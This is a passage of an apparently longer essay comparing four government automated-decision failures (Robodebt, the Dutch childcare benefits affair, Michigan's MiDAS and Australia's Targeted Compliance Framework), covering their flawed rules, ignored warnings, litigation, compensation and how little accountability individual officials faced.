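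People who appealed to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. Each ruling cancelled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal them to a higher court, so other debtors could not learn that anyone had won. The Royal Commission concluded that it was apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. That year the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power.

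The scheme ended when people challenged it in a court whose ruling would affect everyone. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, a client of Victoria Legal Aid, was unlawful. A class action began the same month, and in 2021 the government settled it for about $112 million, on top of repaying the money it had taken.

The Royal Commission, set up by a new government in 2022, could compel people to hand over documents and give evidence. It obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Many of these documents were new to the victims' lawyers, who had settled in 2021 and now had grounds to allege misfeasance in public office. This requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and would cause harm, or recklessly ignored those possibilities.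 Beach records that the claim concerned five senior officials. The government agreed to a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, almost five times the first, so no court decided whether the officials had committed misfeasance.

The judge approved this settlement, which includes $475 million for compensation, in June 2026. People who repaid an unlawful debt can generally take a fixed $1,750, while those with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. The judge expected the last payments in July 2028, thirteen years after Robodebt began. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government above $2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced it was supposed to save $1.7 billion.

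The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined to investigate them in June 2024 because it saw no added value in doing so. Robertson's *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (2025) examined that refusal. The NACC eventually investigated and published its findings in March 2026. According to its *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of another department during the preparation of the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

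The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed departmental shortcomings for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. This is consistent with the Royal Commission's findings, since a minister can neglect his duty to ask questions without being corrupt. The anti-corruption commission also ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges. A woman who had $11,500 taken from her bank account by the government called this "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

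A separate disciplinary inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. Only those who still worked for the government could be fined or demoted.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 a learned model gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The data protection authority later found the use of citizenship discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

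The authority used the score only to choose whom to check. A repayment rule ruined families because it set an all-or-nothing threshold. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill lost the entire benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If the parents could show receipts for only €1,900, the authority demanded the whole €10,000 back. A proportionate rule would have reduced the benefit by the same fraction as the costs, 100/12,000, and reclaimed about €83.

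Officials took part in these decisions by examining the files, but they applied the same unforgiving rule. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the authority's reading of the law for years, until October 2019. It later admitted that it had failed to protect the parents.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo in 2017 that criticised the authority's treatment of one group of parents and advised compensating them. Her superiors set it aside. The national ombudsman reported on the same group that year. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then kept publishing their findings, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice".

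The junior minister in charge of the tax authority had resigned in 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. No other case here had such a visible political consequence, but it did little damage to the prime minister, Mark Rutte. An election was already due two months later. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, his party won, and he formed another government in January 2022. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation.

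Compensation has taken much longer. The government finished assessing all of the more than 69,000 applications at the end of 2025, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Parents the government recognises as victims get at least €30,000, and had received €40,400 on average after this assessment. Some also claim for further losses, and 286 more parents did so in April and May 2026, after the deadline, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publication service. The cabinet hopes to finish all financial compensation by the end of 2027.

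The finance ministry told parliament that it expected the whole operation to cost no more than €11.6 billion, according to a copy of its answers on berthub.eu. Even if all 69,000 applicants had received €40,400 each, the total would be only €2.8 billion. The rest has to cover further damages, the separate schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives, practical support, and administration. Palmen (2026), the lawyer whose warning her superiors had set aside nine years earlier, signed the February 2026 progress report as minister.

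### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began to decide by itself whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. It also searched six years of old claims. When the records didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account the person had stopped using, and treated a failure to reply as a reason to find fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of taking $1,000 too much might owe $5,000, including repayment.

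In a related case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, an American appeals court described one cause of the false findings. When an employer reported a person's wages for a quarter, MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks, including weeks when the person had not worked. Robodebt made the same mistake over longer periods.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports the state's admission that 93% of the fraud findings no person had reviewed were wrong. More than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 had by then turned out to be false, and the state was still checking others. A lawyer for the claimants expected the number of false findings to pass 35,000. The 93% covers only accusations, so it can't be used to work out how many honest claims MiDAS left alone. But almost anybody who had looked at a sample of the accusations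 would have noticed the problem.

Claimants' lawyers sued in 2015, which led the agency to stop making fully automatic fraud findings that year, less than two years after it began. The federal lawsuit that InsuranceNewsNet reported on ended in an agreement that let people have false findings reversed and, in many cases, their money refunded. The state moved the agency's director to another job in January 2017, but no official faced criminal charges.

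It took far longer to settle whether the state owed people more than a refund. In a class action called *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued that the claimants had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in April 2019 that the action was in time, according to Legal News. But the court counted the six-month deadline from when the state first took a person's money, so the ruling excluded everyone whose money the state had first taken more than six months before the claim. In July 2022 the same court decided that the remaining claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights (Michigan Public, 2022). The decision matters outside Michigan because governments often escape such claims by arguing that constitutional rights don't include a right to damages.

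The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people qualified, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), so the average share was nearly $6,700 before costs. The judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering everything or more for the people they had been able to represent. The agency had first estimated that over 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), so more than nine in ten of them got no share.

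### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's most recent failure happened because one word in a statute changed. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, unemployed people get a demerit if they miss a required appointment, job application or other task without a valid reason. After five demerits and an assessment of whether they can meet the requirements, they enter a "penalty zone". People who failed a third time in that zone had their payment cancelled, lost four weeks' money and had to apply again.

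Until April 2022 the law stated that the government "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament changed this to "may", so an official who rejected an excuse had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. But nobody changed the software, so when an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations, which affected 964 people, were unlawful.

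The Ombudsman traced the mistake to a misunderstanding between two teams in the employment department. The policy team assumed that the lawyers knew a computer carried out the cancellations, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording required. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, had asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 and described a meeting on the changes as "critically important". The department replied that it didn't expect any process to change, and the agency raised no further concerns. This is an example of the problem of many hands, though here each team's part in the mistake can be identified. Each team had enough information to ask the question that would have prevented the harm.

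Outside lawyers working on another matter noticed the problem in September 2023. The department took nearly six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. It made no public announcement at the time and told the Ombudsman only in November. He accepted that the department may not have had to act on the first warning, but thought the draft advice had given it enough reason to stop. By continuing the cancellations, the department had left job seekers to bear the risk that they were unlawful.

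The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found that First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. It also criticised the compensation. The department paid only those whose benefit it thought an official would have left in place, and anyone who wanted more had to supply evidence about events up to three years earlier. By 1 December 2025 it had paid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. That is roughly four weeks of benefit, so it typically covered the missed payments but not the loans, late fees or distress that followed.

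The number harmed may be much larger than 964. The Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations under another provision, which applied to people who did not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks, and cited a Guardian report of more than 300,000 illegal cancellations. In 2026 the department adopted a wider compensation process and began inviting people to claim in October. It restarted cancellations under that provision on 26 October, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objected that important questions remained unanswered and said there were more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause.

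The provision behind the 964 cases is still paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan expected it to return in early 2027, with people taking part in key steps of the decision. The 2022 law also required the department to create safeguards for automated decisions. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, the department delayed the safeguards to match them to the government's response. They were still a draft in late October 2026. No official has publicly faced a penalty for the cancellations.

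### The four outcomes compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Targeted Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Average annual income over fortnights and claim back the difference | Check applications with high risk scores; reclaim the whole benefit if parents can't prove they paid their full share | Find fraud automatically when records don't match | Cancel the payment after a third failure in the penalty zone |
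| **What went wrong** | Averages replaced actual income, against the law | Small shortfalls led to huge debts; the score used nationality | Mismatches and silence counted as fraud | The law allowed discretion and the software didn't |
| **People harmed** | About 433,000 | Tens of thousands of parents, and their families | More than 20,000, perhaps 40,000 | 964 in the confirmed group |
| **Early warnings** | Government lawyers in 2014; tribunals | An internal lawyer and the ombudsman in 2017 | Claimants and their lawyers, by 2015 | The payments agency in 2021; outside lawyers in 2023 |
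| **Main forums** | Federal Court, Royal Commission, anti-corruption commission | Parliament, Council of State | Federal court, Michigan Supreme Court | Ombudsman |
| **Time until the rule stopped** | 4 years 4 months | At least 6 years from the start of the risk model | Less than 2 years | 2 years 3 months from the change in the law |
| **Money for victims** | Repayments, A$112 million, then up to A$475 million in compensation | At least €30,000 per recognised victim | Refunds for many; US$20 million for about 3,000 people | A$872,963.80 by December 2025; claims continue |
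| **Consequences for individuals** | Two officials found corrupt, 12 in breach of the conduct code, no criminal charges | A minister resigned, then the cabinet; no criminal investigation | Agency director reassigned; no criminal charges | None made public |

The cases make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In both Australian cases and the Dutch one, somebody inside the government or advising it gave a warning well before the rule stopped. None of these people had the power to stop it, and they had no forum that would hear them while the agency disagreed. Those who did have the power had reasons not to listen. Robodebt was in the budget as a saving, and Dutch officials were under political pressure to be strict about fraud.

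Courts did more than any other body to end Robodebt and MiDAS, but only through rulings that applied to more than one person. Australian tribunals ruled correctly on averaging for years, yet barely slowed Robodebt. When a department can lose an individual case with little consequence and go on treating everyone else the same way, appeals can give it little reason to change. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court made matters worse by approving the repayment rule, which left journalists and members of parliament to challenge it.

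Robodebt gives some support to the view that a written rule is easier to correct than a person's judgement. Once the Australian government admitted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the people affected from its own records, because every such debt contained the same error. The Dutch government had to examine more than 69,000 applications one by one, since each family's losses and dealings with officials were different. But being able to check a rule is of little use while the agency that runs it can ignore the results. Robodebt's method was simple enough to check with a quick hand calculation from the day it started, and it still ran for over four years.

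### How far up the blame went

People near the top were blamed, though usually for something other than choosing the rule. Withnell and Wilson were found corrupt because they misled other officials. An official who had openly recommended averaging and told everyone about the legal risk would not have been found corrupt on those grounds. This isn't a criticism of the investigators, since anti-corruption law is designed to catch dishonesty. But it means people can harm hundreds of thousands of others through haste or a lack of curiosity and face no consequence beyond a day of uncomfortable questioning.

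The Royal Commission into Robodebt questioned ministers and senior officials in public for days and published harsh findings about them by name. By Bovens's definition, they had to give an account, and a ruined reputation counts as a consequence. The Greens' complaint that Robodebt's architects "walked away scot-free", quoted in The Point (2026), is therefore a little too strong. But damage to a reputation bears no relation to the size of the harm, and a retired official can wait for it to pass.

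The institutions answered more fully than the individuals, mostly by paying. The payments helped the victims but are a weak deterrent. Knight Capital lost its own money within 45 minutes, while these governments paid years later with taxpayers' money, often after the responsible minister had left the post. In Australia, one government introduced Robodebt and a later one agreed to the second, larger settlement.

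Delay also determined who received compensation. Michigan's time limit excluded most of the people MiDAS had accused. Australia's job seekers had to reconstruct what they had lost because of a missed payment three years earlier. Some of Robodebt's victims died before either settlement, and the second settlement needed a category for bereaved relatives who had become ill as a result.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations in 2026 because it considered the reforms made after the Royal Commission sufficient to prevent the same corrupt conduct. Those reforms may well be enough to prevent officials from lying to colleagues, but seven months later the Ombudsman found that the government's aged-care algorithm did not comply with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions.

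All four cases are famous because somebody eventually exposed them, so they can't show how often faulty rules go unexposed. Robodebt demanded money from some 433,000 people, which gave them a reason to fight it. A rule that underpays people, like the one in Anna's town, gives them much less reason to call a lawyer, and many of them will never know they have lost anything.
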